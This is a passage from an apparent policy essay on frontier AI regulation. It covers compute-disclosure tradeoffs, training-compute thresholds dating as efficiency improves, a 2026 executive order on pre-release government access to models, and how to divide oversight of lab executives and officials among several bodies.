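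Disclosure could also speed up the race between labs. Charnock and colleagues note that if one company reveals it is moving a lot of computing power to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. They again propose sharing the precise figures only with regulators and trusted outsiders.

Rules may also go out of date before anyone enforces them. Illinois passed its law in 2026, but companies don't have to begin audits until 2028. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold. The rules would probably still cover the largest labs, because they keep training bigger models, but a smaller company could build a model as dangerous as today's covered ones without reaching the threshold. From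 January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to such definitions every year, but the changes will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Supporters of these laws can reply that companies write the frameworks themselves and must review them every year, so the technical rules can change without new legislation. This flexibility is useful for an honest company, but also for one that wants to promise very little.

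AI companies' objections can also affect the rules meant to restrain them, including how much officials get to see. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking for government access to advanced models before their release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month's access instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes a consultant's account that Trump delayed signing the stricter version after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026). The shorter review may have been reasonable, but access just before release would come too late to catch an insider who had been misusing the model internally for months.

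Government officials could misuse their access too. Tom Davidson's research on AI-enabled coups includes a president among the people who might seize power. SB 53 and the Illinois law both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If an executive said his unusual access was for a government project, a state official might struggle to challenge him.

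Dividing oversight between a state attorney general, an auditor, independent directors and the European AI Office would make it harder for one politician or company to control all the overseers. But it would also increase the number of people who could leak, and each overseer might assume that another was checking executives' permissions. One way to avoid that assumption would be to name a single overseer to receive a record of every change to an executive's permissions, and give the others the right to inspect it.
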